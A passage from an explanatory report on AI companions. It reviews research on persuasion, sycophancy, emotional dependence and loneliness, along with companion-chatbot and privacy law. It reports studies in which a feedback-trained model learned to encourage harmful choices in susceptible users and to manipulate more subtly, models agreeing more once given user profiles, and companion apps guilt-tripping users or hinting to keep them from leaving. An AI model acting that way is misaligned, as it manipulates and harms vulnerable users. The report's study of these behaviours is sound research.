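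Some of the effect could also build up over repeated conversations. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants a month later, between 36% and 42% of the opinion change that GPT-4o had produced remained. They did not test repeated persuasion, and familiarity could instead weaken the effect, since Maya might learn to notice when Theo is pushing her. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* warns against assuming that these political effects would be the same size in health, and the same caution applies to companionship.

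The closest evidence on influence over time comes from Google DeepMind. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) analysed 992 people who sought relationship advice from a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. It randomly assigned each person a chatbot that kept nothing between sessions, one that received summaries of earlier sessions, or one that received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

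The two informed chatbots mostly did not gain more influence over users during the week than the ordinary chatbot did. Participants felt closer to the chatbot and became more willing to take its advice over time, whichever version they had. After the first session, users of the informed chatbots were less willing to take advice than the others. The researchers suggest that a chatbot which seems to know a stranger may feel intrusive. But the chatbot with memory had nothing to remember on the first day and differed from the ordinary one only in its instructions to personalise, so its knowledge can't explain why people resisted its advice.

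Two exploratory results give more reason for concern. In a task at the end of the study, people whose chatbot had memory accepted more of its plausible suggestions for using a household object, though no more of its impossible ones. The rate at which they revealed personal details also grew faster, although they did not report disclosing more. Neither analysis corrected for the number of comparisons, so either result could be due to chance. If the second result holds up, memory widens the information gap by prompting users to reveal more without noticing.

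No chatbot in this trial was set up to sell a product or promote an opinion. The trial measured how much influence a helpful assistant gains by knowing someone, and the result might differ if a provider gave the same assistant a commercial goal. Five days is also short compared with Maya's three months.

### Learning whom to please

A model can learn to influence people without being told to. Companies often train models on people's reactions, such as a thumbs up or down, and different people approve of different replies.

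*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the risk with Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. Over repeated rounds of conversation and training, the researchers made approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Most approved of sound advice, but a minority, whose background suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, approved when it encouraged them to give in. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

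In a simplified example, 98 of 100 users approve only of sound advice and two approve only of encouragement. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 approvals, and one that encourages everyone gets two. A model that can tell the two groups apart gets all 100. Training for approval therefore rewards the model for finding the susceptible users, though nobody intended that. Testing can easily miss this behaviour. If 2% of a large population were susceptible, a test with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of including none of them.

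Maya's memory entries could supply the same kind of cue, since they record a relapse and a worry about debt. If users with similar entries tended to reward reassurance, a model could learn to reassure them when it should challenge them.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead. However, the users were simulated, and the researchers had planted the cues that they were susceptible.

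Later work with human ratings found weaker pressure towards agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) examined three datasets in which people had compared chatbot replies. People preferred the more agreeable reply in a larger share of comparisons than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The differences were often largest where the user was right.

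One case within the average is worrying. When users made unfounded claims about morality or their dealings with other people, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies to their own questions. It was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values in five countries, which means those raters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. Much of what Maya tells Theo about her husband is this kind of claim, so a provider that trained on its own users' votes might teach its model to take her side too readily. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so who votes may not explain the whole gap between them.

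Many developers now use a language model instead of people to grade replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 admirable values, such as empathy, that seemed likely to make such a judge favour flattery. They trained versions of a small model with judges that rewarded each value, and other versions with judges that rewarded its opposite. The first group agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time and the second 36.9%, a modest gap given that the researchers chose the values expecting one. Supportiveness, an obvious goal for a companion, produced the largest gap, about six points. One judge's criteria for supportiveness rewarded replies to users that "validate their views".

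These results make it plausible that training for warmth produces some undeserved agreement. They don't show a model singling out susceptible people, and the evidence here for that is still the 2024 simulation.

### Does memory make models more agreeable?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users more than it should, and knowing more about a user gives the model more to agree with.

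*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 US college students used a chatbot as they normally would, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then had five models give personal advice, with and without material from those conversations. A judging model checked whether the advice mentioned any fault on the user's part. When the models had a memory profile of the user, overly agreeable advice increased by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. The profile made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout, though the full conversations raised its rate by 25%. Neither made a significant difference for GPT 5.1, the newest of the five.

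Invented conversations that did not involve the user raised Llama's rate by 15%, so some of its increase had little to do with information about the user. Moreover, advice that finds no fault with someone may be correct.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues addressed both problems. They tested 14 models on questions from invented users and counted agreement as a failure only when the user's claim did not warrant it. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the user.

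The total increase fell to between 2.4 and 3.5 points when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. A long series of maths, science and coding questions, without any profile, slightly reduced inappropriate agreement. Providers can therefore reduce the problem without giving up memory, for instance by leaving the profile out when a user asks for a judgement. These profiles were explicit and written for a test, so the figures don't show how often a real companion AI agrees inappropriately.

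With memory, a chatbot can also wrongly agree with a user about what it said in the past. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots with memory, includes cases where a model confirms a memory it does not have. For example, Maya might tell Theo that last week he said one glass of wine would be fine. If Theo agreed but had never said it, she would be relying on advice he never gave.

Sycophancy steers people towards what they already want to do or believe. If Maya is looking for permission to drink at a wedding, a companion that knows how hard her year has been may find a sympathetic reason to give it. This could harm her even if the companion's provider gained nothing. Because models tend to be sycophantic, such a response is not evidence that the company is using her history against her.

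### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

The most direct evidence of commercial practice concerns how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports an audit of six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and classified them by hand. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something they would miss or ignored the goodbye.

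The rates of manipulative replies were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. The headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the other five apps. With Flourish included, 31% of replies (374 of 1,200) were manipulative.

These rates apply only when a user says goodbye. In three sets of conversations the researchers examined, between 12% and 23% contained a farewell, though farewells were more common in longer chats. The audit also cannot show why the companions replied as they did. A company may have designed the replies to keep users in the app, but a model can also imitate clingy characters from fiction, and on Character.AI, users write many of the characters themselves. Flourish's result does show that a companion can let users leave without pressing them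 to stay.

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave a randomly assigned reply, and participants could then leave or continue. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The neutral goodbye was worded differently in the two experiments.

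| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average time people stayed | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Protests that the user has not answered | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 48 |
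| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 70 |

Every tactic kept people longer than a neutral goodbye did, but not because they enjoyed it. The hint kept them by making them curious, while anger led people to send more messages without staying much longer. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many stayed to be polite, including one participant who, after several pleas, assured the chatbot that it had "been more than enough".

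Even the most effective tactic kept people in the app for less than an extra minute and a half, and the experiment did not measure whether they came back the next day. Pleading and grabbing made people much more inclined to quit, but the hint did not. A company that tested farewells for keeping users in the app without driving them away would probably settle on the hint. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas says that people are not very good at detecting this tactic. That may be too strong, because participants in the second experiment, when asked, rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

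None of this required intimate knowledge, so a provider can keep Maya talking for another minute without knowing about her divorce. The companions in the audit had exchanged only a few messages, either with a new user or in a new chat. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

Users who are strongly attached to a companion may respond differently. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, predicts that pleas will work better on them, because leaving would mean giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need help. This prediction is still untested. The participants in the experiment, who felt little guilt about leaving, had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes, while Maya has been talking to Theo for three months.

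## Does confiding in an AI lead to emotional dependence?

Emotional dependence means relying on an AI for emotional support so much that its absence causes distress or it displaces other support. Maya has talked to Theo, her companion AI, most nights for three months. She may depend on him, or she may just enjoy the habit. Dependence would make the information gap harder to escape, because she might keep confiding in him even after learning something about the company that would otherwise have made her stop.

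### Heavy use, attachment and dependence

Hours of use are a poor measure of dependence. Someone who works with Claude all day may not mind switching to a rival product. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) instead studies problematic use, meaning use that a person finds hard to regulate and that interferes with the rest of life. The study adapted a questionnaire about ChatGPT that covers preoccupation, lost sleep, hiding use from others and turning to the chatbot to relieve anxiety. The questionnaire's criteria come from research on internet and gaming addiction, which borrowed them from diagnoses of substance disorders. Some critics object to treating intensive use as a disorder without clear evidence of lost control and harm.

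Attachment differs from dependence. De Freitas lists four signs of attachment: wanting to stay close, distress at separation, seeking comfort from the companion when upset, and drawing enough security from it to get on with life. He cites a survey in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. Attachment can be good for people. If talking to Theo calmed Maya enough to ring her sister, she would be attached to him without depending on him. But distress at separation is a sign of both attachment and dependence, so researchers cannot distinguish the two by measuring distress alone.

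Attachment and dependence can also develop separately. In one experiment, people used chatbots for at least ten minutes a day to talk about their feelings and relationships. After five weeks they were more attached to the chatbots but no more dependent on them. A year later, Suh and colleagues had 114 participants from both arms fill in the questionnaire on problematic use. They scored an average of 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only seven scored above the midpoint.

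Transcripts give a more alarming figure, but it mostly reflects confiding rather than dependence. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 114 conversations donated by 110 users of Replika and Character.AI, and found at least one sign of "emotional overreliance" in 63.2% of them and observable harm in 10.5%. The most frequent sign was sharing details of one's private life, and the most widespread was treating the AI as a genuine companion. Users looked to the AI for comfort in only 16 conversations (14%), and five conversations contained about 61% of all the messages with any sign of overreliance. Transcripts can also miss dependence, because a user who skips dinner with friends to talk to a companion may never mention it.

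Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether language models could detect these 14 signs, and at least one model setup met their accuracy target for 12 of them. The test sets contained more positive examples than ordinary chats do, so false alarms would be more common in practice. Even so, a provider that ran such a detector on Maya's chats might notice her growing reliance before she did, and could use that knowledge to help her or to keep her subscribed.

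### What trials of companionship found

Lonely people may be more likely to seek out companion AIs, so a survey that finds that users are lonely cannot show that the AI made them lonely. Trials avoid this problem by assigning people at random.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effects they reported on their relationships. The Replika group wanted company more after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two weeks, but the difference had disappeared by day 21. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika group said they had continued chatting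 with it, while 62% of the other group said they had continued playing the games.

This suggests that people who did not seek out a companion do not quickly become dependent on one. But the researchers had told the Replika group to avoid disclosing sensitive information, so the trial tested companionship without much of the confiding. The trial was also small, with about 78 people in each group, so it would often miss an effect smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations. Bigger trials have found effects far smaller than that.

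Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) included personal conversations in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a 28-day ChatGPT trial with 981 participants. They assigned each participant a topic and either text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. Personal conversations made people more willing to choose an AI for personal issues, but neither the topic nor the voice significantly affected loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

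Participants who chose to use ChatGPT for longer did worse on all four measures, whichever group they were in. These associations were small, as Guingrich and Graziano point out, with coefficients no larger than 0.06. The associations also do not show that longer use caused the worse results, because participants who were becoming lonelier may have chosen to talk more. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show how they would have fared without it.

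### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship. They made five versions of Meta's Llama model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and sociable, using a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to strengthen a trait or subtracted to weaken it. They asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,506 others to have a single conversation. They also randomly assigned people to emotional or political topics, and to a model with or without access to their earlier chats.

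The researchers borrowed the distinction between wanting and liking from the study of addiction, where people can keep wanting something they like less and less. They measured liking by asking how engaging and likeable each conversation was, and wanting mainly by how sad people felt when conversations ended. All ratings ran from 0 to 100.

People found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Over the month, people who used the warmer versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and their sadness grew faster. Users of every version felt less understood as the weeks passed. The effects on attachment were greatest for a moderately warm version and weaker for the warmest. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was a little cooler than that moderate version.

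The result is worrying, but most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. People can be sad about losing access without craving the chatbot or being unable to give it up.

Kirk and colleagues also found that liking fell while wanting rose in 23% of participants. That figure means little by itself, because about 25% would show this pattern by chance if both trends were random and unrelated. The differences between groups are more informative. The pattern was roughly four percentage points more common with a warm version than with a cold one, and about nine points more common when people discussed emotional topics with a warm version than when they discussed politics with a cold one.

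Giving the model access to earlier chats made little difference to most outcomes, though people clearly noticed it. A warm manner alone made the model seem to know them better. Maya may therefore think she feels close to Theo because he remembers their chats, when the closeness comes mainly from the way he talks.

Using the AI for a month did not measurably improve people's lives. Their emotional and social health was about the same whether they used a warm or a cold version. People who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They were no worse off than people who had only one conversation, so the emotional conversations may have failed to help rather than done harm. This comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

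### Evidence that companions help

AI companions can relieve loneliness in the short term. De Freitas reviews experiments, including his own, in which talking to one reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal. People felt better mainly because they felt heard. With daily use, each conversation brought relief again, but the effect did not build up over the week.

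Longer-term benefits are also possible. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which college students who used a wellness-oriented companion improved in well-being compared with those who did not get the app. They also felt more connected to their university, so the companion did not seem to pull them away from other people. However, the comparison group received nothing in place of the app, so another daily exercise might have worked as well.

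A companion may still help less than a person would. In another trial that De Freitas discusses, texting daily with a randomly chosen fellow participant reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot. The human pairs had first met briefly in person, which may have given them an advantage. Maya often has nobody to talk to at midnight, so a companion that helps less than a person could still be worth having.

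Benefits can also be large for a few people. In one survey, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. The survey had no comparison group, so nobody can know what would have happened to them without the app, but the small benefit to the average user is not a good reason to dismiss their reports.

### Less time with other people

Longer observational studies have followed users for about a year. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes one by the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, who surveyed 2,149 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia up to four times over 12 months. People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People who used chatbots more in this way also tended to feel more isolated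 four months later.

This pattern would fit a vicious circle. But when Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, low connection still predicted more chatbot use, while chatbot use no longer predicted lower connection. They call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

Companions may take up time that people would have spent with others. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Users who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. This held whether the researchers measured engagement by intensity of use, companionship or self-disclosure.

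The link is weak. For disclosure, multiplying its two steps (about −0.15 and 0.14) gives −0.02, so someone who disclosed one standard deviation more would be expected to have 0.02 standard deviations lower well-being by this route. The study also measured time with people only in the second survey, at the same time as the engagement that was supposed to affect it, so the effect could run the other way. Someone whose friends had moved away might have turned to Character.AI.

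An experiment has tested displacement more directly, though not for companion AIs. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day, and blocked their access to more than thirty assistants. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey. Some participants said they had asked friends, family or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI.

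Most of the trial's participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the topics in their chats concerned relationships or personal reflection. An assistant may therefore make people slightly lonelier without anyone depending on it emotionally. Giving up AI also did not significantly affect participants' emotional state, whereas strongly dependent users would probably have felt worse. But the trial recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which may have excluded the most dependent. Participants also knew what they had given up, so some may have made a special effort to see friends.

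### Does disclosure feed attachment?

The evidence that confiding itself matters starts with Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users. People who used chatbots more intensively overall had higher well-being, but those who gave companionship as their main reason had lower well-being than other users. How much lower depended on how much they disclosed:

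| Self-disclosure to chatbots | Well-being of companionship users compared with others |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 0.10 points higher |
| Average | 0.28 points lower |
| One standard deviation above average | 0.66 points lower |

These figures come from the survey's regression, in which each extra standard deviation of disclosure went with well-being 0.38 points lower for companionship users, relative to other users. For people who used chatbots for other reasons, more disclosure went with slightly higher well-being.

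Maya, who sought out companionship and tells Theo almost everything, would belong in the bottom row. But people may disclose more because they are already in trouble, so this does not mean that confiding made anyone unhappy. Of the highly disclosing conversations the researchers examined, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts. The pattern was also statistically significant only when the researchers classified people by whether they chose companionship as their main reason for use, as about 12% did. When they instead identified companionship from people's descriptions of their chatbots, the effect of disclosure was smaller and could have been due to chance.

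A possible explanation is that disclosure builds attachment, which leads to more disclosure. For example, a user might tell her companion AI about a relapse, feel understood, grow closer to it, and tell it more the next night. If this is right, dependence and the information gap grow together, because each disclosure adds to the provider's record.

The randomized trial by Kirk and colleagues provides causal evidence for part of the first step. People who discussed emotional topics with the chatbot relied on it 8.6 points more, out of 100, than those who discussed politics, and felt more understood by it, by 3.5 points. However, the measure of reliance included wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, which is less natural for people who have spent the month debating policy with it. Fang and colleagues also assigned topics at random and found no significant effect of topic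 on emotional dependence.

The evidence that attachment leads to more disclosure is weaker. In the Kirk trial, people who discussed emotional topics also felt more comfortable disclosing personal information than those who discussed politics. The difference grew from about 4 points in the first week to 9 in the fourth, as we would expect if attachment and disclosure reinforce each other. Warm versions also raised both attachment and comfort with disclosure, but a warm manner may encourage each directly, without either causing the other. No trial here changed people's attachment alone and then measured what they disclosed.

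The year-long study of Character.AI users supports only part of the loop. Intensive use in the first survey predicted more disclosure a year later, but disclosure in the first survey did not predict more intensive use or more companionship. This suggests that people disclose more as a chatbot becomes part of daily life, rather than becoming dependent because they disclosed. But the surveys were a year apart, so they could have missed a loop that ended within the first few weeks.

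Suh and colleagues' follow-up links problematic use to emotional use more generally. Problematic use correlated more strongly with using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties (0.69) than with how often people used it (0.44). Even people who had mainly wanted information or help with learning a year earlier scored higher on problematic use if they had come to use AI for emotional purposes. But the questionnaire on problematic use covers turning to the chatbot to relieve anxiety, so some of the correlation comes from overlap between the measures. The study also measured emotional and problematic use at the same time, so it doesn't show which came first.

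A version of Guingrich and Graziano's trial could directly test whether confiding in a companion increases attachment to it. Researchers could give everyone the same companion, let a randomly chosen half confide freely, ask the other half to withhold personal details, and compare how attached the two groups become.

### Why the results conflict

Studies disagree partly because they sample different people. Surveys of companion users include many people who were already lonely, which makes companionship look harmful. Trials tend to recruit people who did not seek a companion and use one because they are paid to, so they may miss harm to the people most drawn to companions. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) also cites research in which effects varied with age, attachment style and patterns of use, so two sound studies with different samples can find different average effects.

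Long studies also lose some of the participants whose outcomes matter most. In Zhang and colleagues' year-long Character.AI study, heavy users were less likely to answer the second survey. Of the people who dropped out before Suh and colleagues' follow-up, 74% had reported a mental health condition, compared with 47% of those who stayed. Both teams checked for such differences, and Zhang and colleagues adjusted their estimates, but no adjustment can recover the outcomes of the people who dropped out.

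Most of the trials lasted between two and six weeks, and Maya has been talking to Theo for twice as long as the longest trial. Brief trials can detect the comfort of a new companion but miss a slow loss of human contact or a dependence that takes months to develop. They can also overstate a problem that fades as the novelty wears off.

The studies also compare different products with different alternatives:

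| Evidence | AI and how people used it | Compared with | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas | Short conversations with a companion | YouTube, a journal or a human stranger | Relief similar to a stranger's, greater than the other activities |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika, avoiding sensitive disclosures | Word games | No significant difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm versions of a chatbot | Cold versions | No detectable difference in social health, which included loneliness |
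| Zhao and colleagues | Assistants, mainly for productivity | Two weeks without AI | Slightly lonelier with AI |

These results can all be true. Talking to Theo could ease Maya's loneliness tonight and still leave her lonelier after a few months if it regularly replaced calls to her sister.

Averages can also hide severe harm to a few people. If 2% of users became so dependent that their well-being fell by one standard deviation, and everyone else stayed the same, the average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations. None of these trials was large enough to detect a change that small.

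## What does existing law require of companies that hold confidences?

US laws on companion chatbots mostly cover what a chatbot tells users about itself and how it responds to someone in crisis. They rarely restrict what the provider does with the conversations, which is mainly governed by older privacy and consumer protection laws. Such laws protect people much more in the European Union than in most of the United States.

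*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) lists eleven US states with chatbot laws as of June 2026. It leaves out Utah, whose law covers only mental health chatbots. The table compares several of these laws with the main rules in the EU and China.

| Law | In force | Main duties | Who can sue or enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's mental health chatbot law | 7 May 2025 | AI notice; limits on selling or sharing messages and on using them for adverts | State consumer protection division |
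| New York's companion law | 5 November 2025 | AI notice; crisis protocol; nothing on stored chats | Attorney general |
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | AI notice if the chatbot could mislead people; crisis protocol; safeguards for minors; nothing on stored chats | Anyone a violation injures |
| Washington's HB 2225 and Oregon's SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | AI reminders; crisis protocols; safeguards for minors | Individuals can sue under both |
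| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | May 2018 | A legal basis and stated purpose for each use of personal data; access and deletion | Regulators and individuals |
| EU AI Act | Manipulation bans February 2025; AI notice August 2026 | No harmful manipulation; AI notice | Regulators |
| China's rules on human-like AI services | Draft, December 2025 | AI notice; consent before training on chats; an option to delete them | Regulators |

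### Telling users they are talking to an AI

The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires a companion to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though it need not do so more than once a day, and at least every three hours during a long one. The California Legislature's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires a notice for adults only if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human. The EU's AI Act makes a similar exception when it is obvious that the user is dealing with an AI. The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) requires a notice before the first use, after a gap of seven days, and whenever a user asks.

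Suppose Maya talked to Theo for an hour on each of 80 nights and never went a week without talking to him. In New York she would see the notice about 80 times. In Utah, if Theo counted as a mental health chatbot, she might see it once, on the first evening. In California she might never see it, because a reasonable person who had opened a companion app and named its persona would know it was software. The notice describes Theo, but most of what Maya doesn't know concerns the provider. No state's notice would tell her who can read her chats, what the app has saved about her relapse or how the provider hopes to profit from her.

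Notices matter for people who mistake a chatbot for a person. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against Character Technologies alleges that the company's chatbots assured users, including vulnerable children, that they were real. But many users already know they are talking to an AI. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, argue that notices rest on the assumption that users act on facts rather than on the emotions a conversation arouses. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn’t noticed* (2025) quotes a Reddit user who had an AI partner: "I don’t doubt the reality of my relationship with her".

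Teo and colleagues want companies to explain how they train their chatbots and to describe the benefits and dangers of using them. That would tell Maya something about the provider's purposes, but she would still need a separate account of her own record.

The newer state laws follow the same pattern. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists reminders, crisis referrals and protections for minors as their common features. Washington will require reminders every three hours for adults and every hour for minors, while Oregon will require regular reminders only for minors. Both laws take effect in January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

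Crisis rules can require a provider to learn more about its users. The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires companions to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm and refer users to help. California went further in September 2026 with SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. Under that law, a company must alert the parents if its chatbot detects a threat of self-harm by a minor (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The safety case for this is strong, but it requires companies to pass on certain confidences, and a teenager who finds that out may stop confiding.

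### Limits on using what people say

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines an AI companion as a system that simulates a sustained relationship by keeping information from earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and carrying on a dialogue about personal matters. Yet the law does not limit what information a companion may keep or what else the provider may do with it. It also excludes systems designed and marketed primarily for efficiency, research or technical help, so it may not protect someone who confides in an assistant. SB 243 is more likely to cover assistants, because its definition depends on what a chatbot can do, but it does not regulate stored chats either.

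Utah's law restricts the use of confidences much more. A supplier may not sell users' messages or identifiable health information, or share them with third parties, with a few exceptions for health information. For instance, it may share health information with a contractor if the chatbot needs this to work, but both companies must then follow federal medical privacy rules. The law has no exception for the sale of a whole company, so a failing provider could find it harder to pass its users' chats to a buyer.

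The supplier also may not use what someone types to choose which product to advertise to them or how to present the advert, but it may use their messages to decide whether to show an advert for the chatbot itself. If the law covered Maya's app, the supplier could notice that she was having a bad night and pick that moment to show her its standard subscription advert, but it could not tailor the advert to her.

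Utah's law doesn't stop a supplier from training its own models on users' messages. It covers only chatbots that hold conversations like those with a therapist and that either claim to help with mental health or would lead a reasonable person to believe they could. Theo might not be covered, because Maya's app offers company rather than treatment.

The GDPR is broader because it applies to personal data whatever the product. A company needs a legal basis for each use, must tell people what it will use their data for, and generally may not reuse the data for an incompatible purpose. Health information, such as Maya's relapse, usually requires explicit consent or another specific exemption. If she lived in Rome and agreed to let Theo remember the relapse, the provider could not treat that as permission to use the information for adverts. Teo and colleagues point out that an emotional bond with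 a chatbot can influence what people agree to, which is a weakness in relying on consent.

China's internet regulator proposed rules for human-like AI in December 2025. The draft would require providers to get separate consent before training on users' conversations and to let users delete their chat histories. The consent requirement would change existing practice, since the Chinese platforms in Zhan and colleagues' study trained on chats by default. The final rules may differ.

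### Seeing, deleting and inferring

Utah's law, New York's companion law and SB 243 give users no right to see or delete what a provider has stored. People in the EU have both rights under the GDPR, and Dash and colleagues used the right of access to obtain their participants' ChatGPT data. The California Consumer Privacy Act gives California residents similar rights against larger companies, and SB 243 leaves that law in place.

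These rights matter less if they cover only what users typed. Chesterman (2026) argues in *AI companions are coming. Privacy rules are not ready* that traditional privacy law focuses on collection: what data a company gathers, whether the person consented, how long the company keeps the data and with whom it shares them. But a companion can infer from someone's tone, hesitations and recurring subjects that they are lonely or easy to manipulate. Chesterman therefore calls for "inference protection", which would ask whether a company drew sensitive conclusions, whether it needed them and whether it used them to influence the person.

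The weakness is real, but existing law covers inferences better than the argument implies. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that personal data can include opinions and assessments about a person. If Maya lived in the EU, a stored note that she was likely to relapse again would therefore count as her personal data. Washington's My Health My Data Act, a 2023 privacy law, expressly covers health information that a company infers from other data. In 2022, California's attorney general concluded that people's right to see their personal information includes inferences a company has generated to profile them.

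The right to delete is narrower in California, because it applies only to information that the company collected from the consumer. Maya might be able to see a note that she was hiding her drinking, but have a right to delete only the messages that led to it, so the company could keep the note after the messages were gone.

The larger problem is finding the inferences at all. Teo and colleagues note that users often can't tell when a system is inferring their emotions, what it has concluded or whether it is right. A company can hand over a written profile, but not a conclusion that exists only while the model writes a reply. For such conclusions, rules on how a company uses inferences, such as Utah's limits on advertising, may work better than a right to see them. Enforcing those rules would still require someone able to check the company's systems.

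### Manipulation and harms that build up

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

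That threshold excludes much of the steering a companion could do. If Theo persuaded Maya to buy a $15 subscription on a bad night, or made her feel guilty enough to stay another minute, the harm would probably be too small. Encouraging her to drink could be serious enough, but a regulator would still have to show that Theo had distorted her behaviour. The Bennett School of Public Policy points out that the AI Act's separate rules on emotion recognition cover only biometric data, such as faces and voices. They would not apply if Theo inferred Maya's mood from her typed messages.

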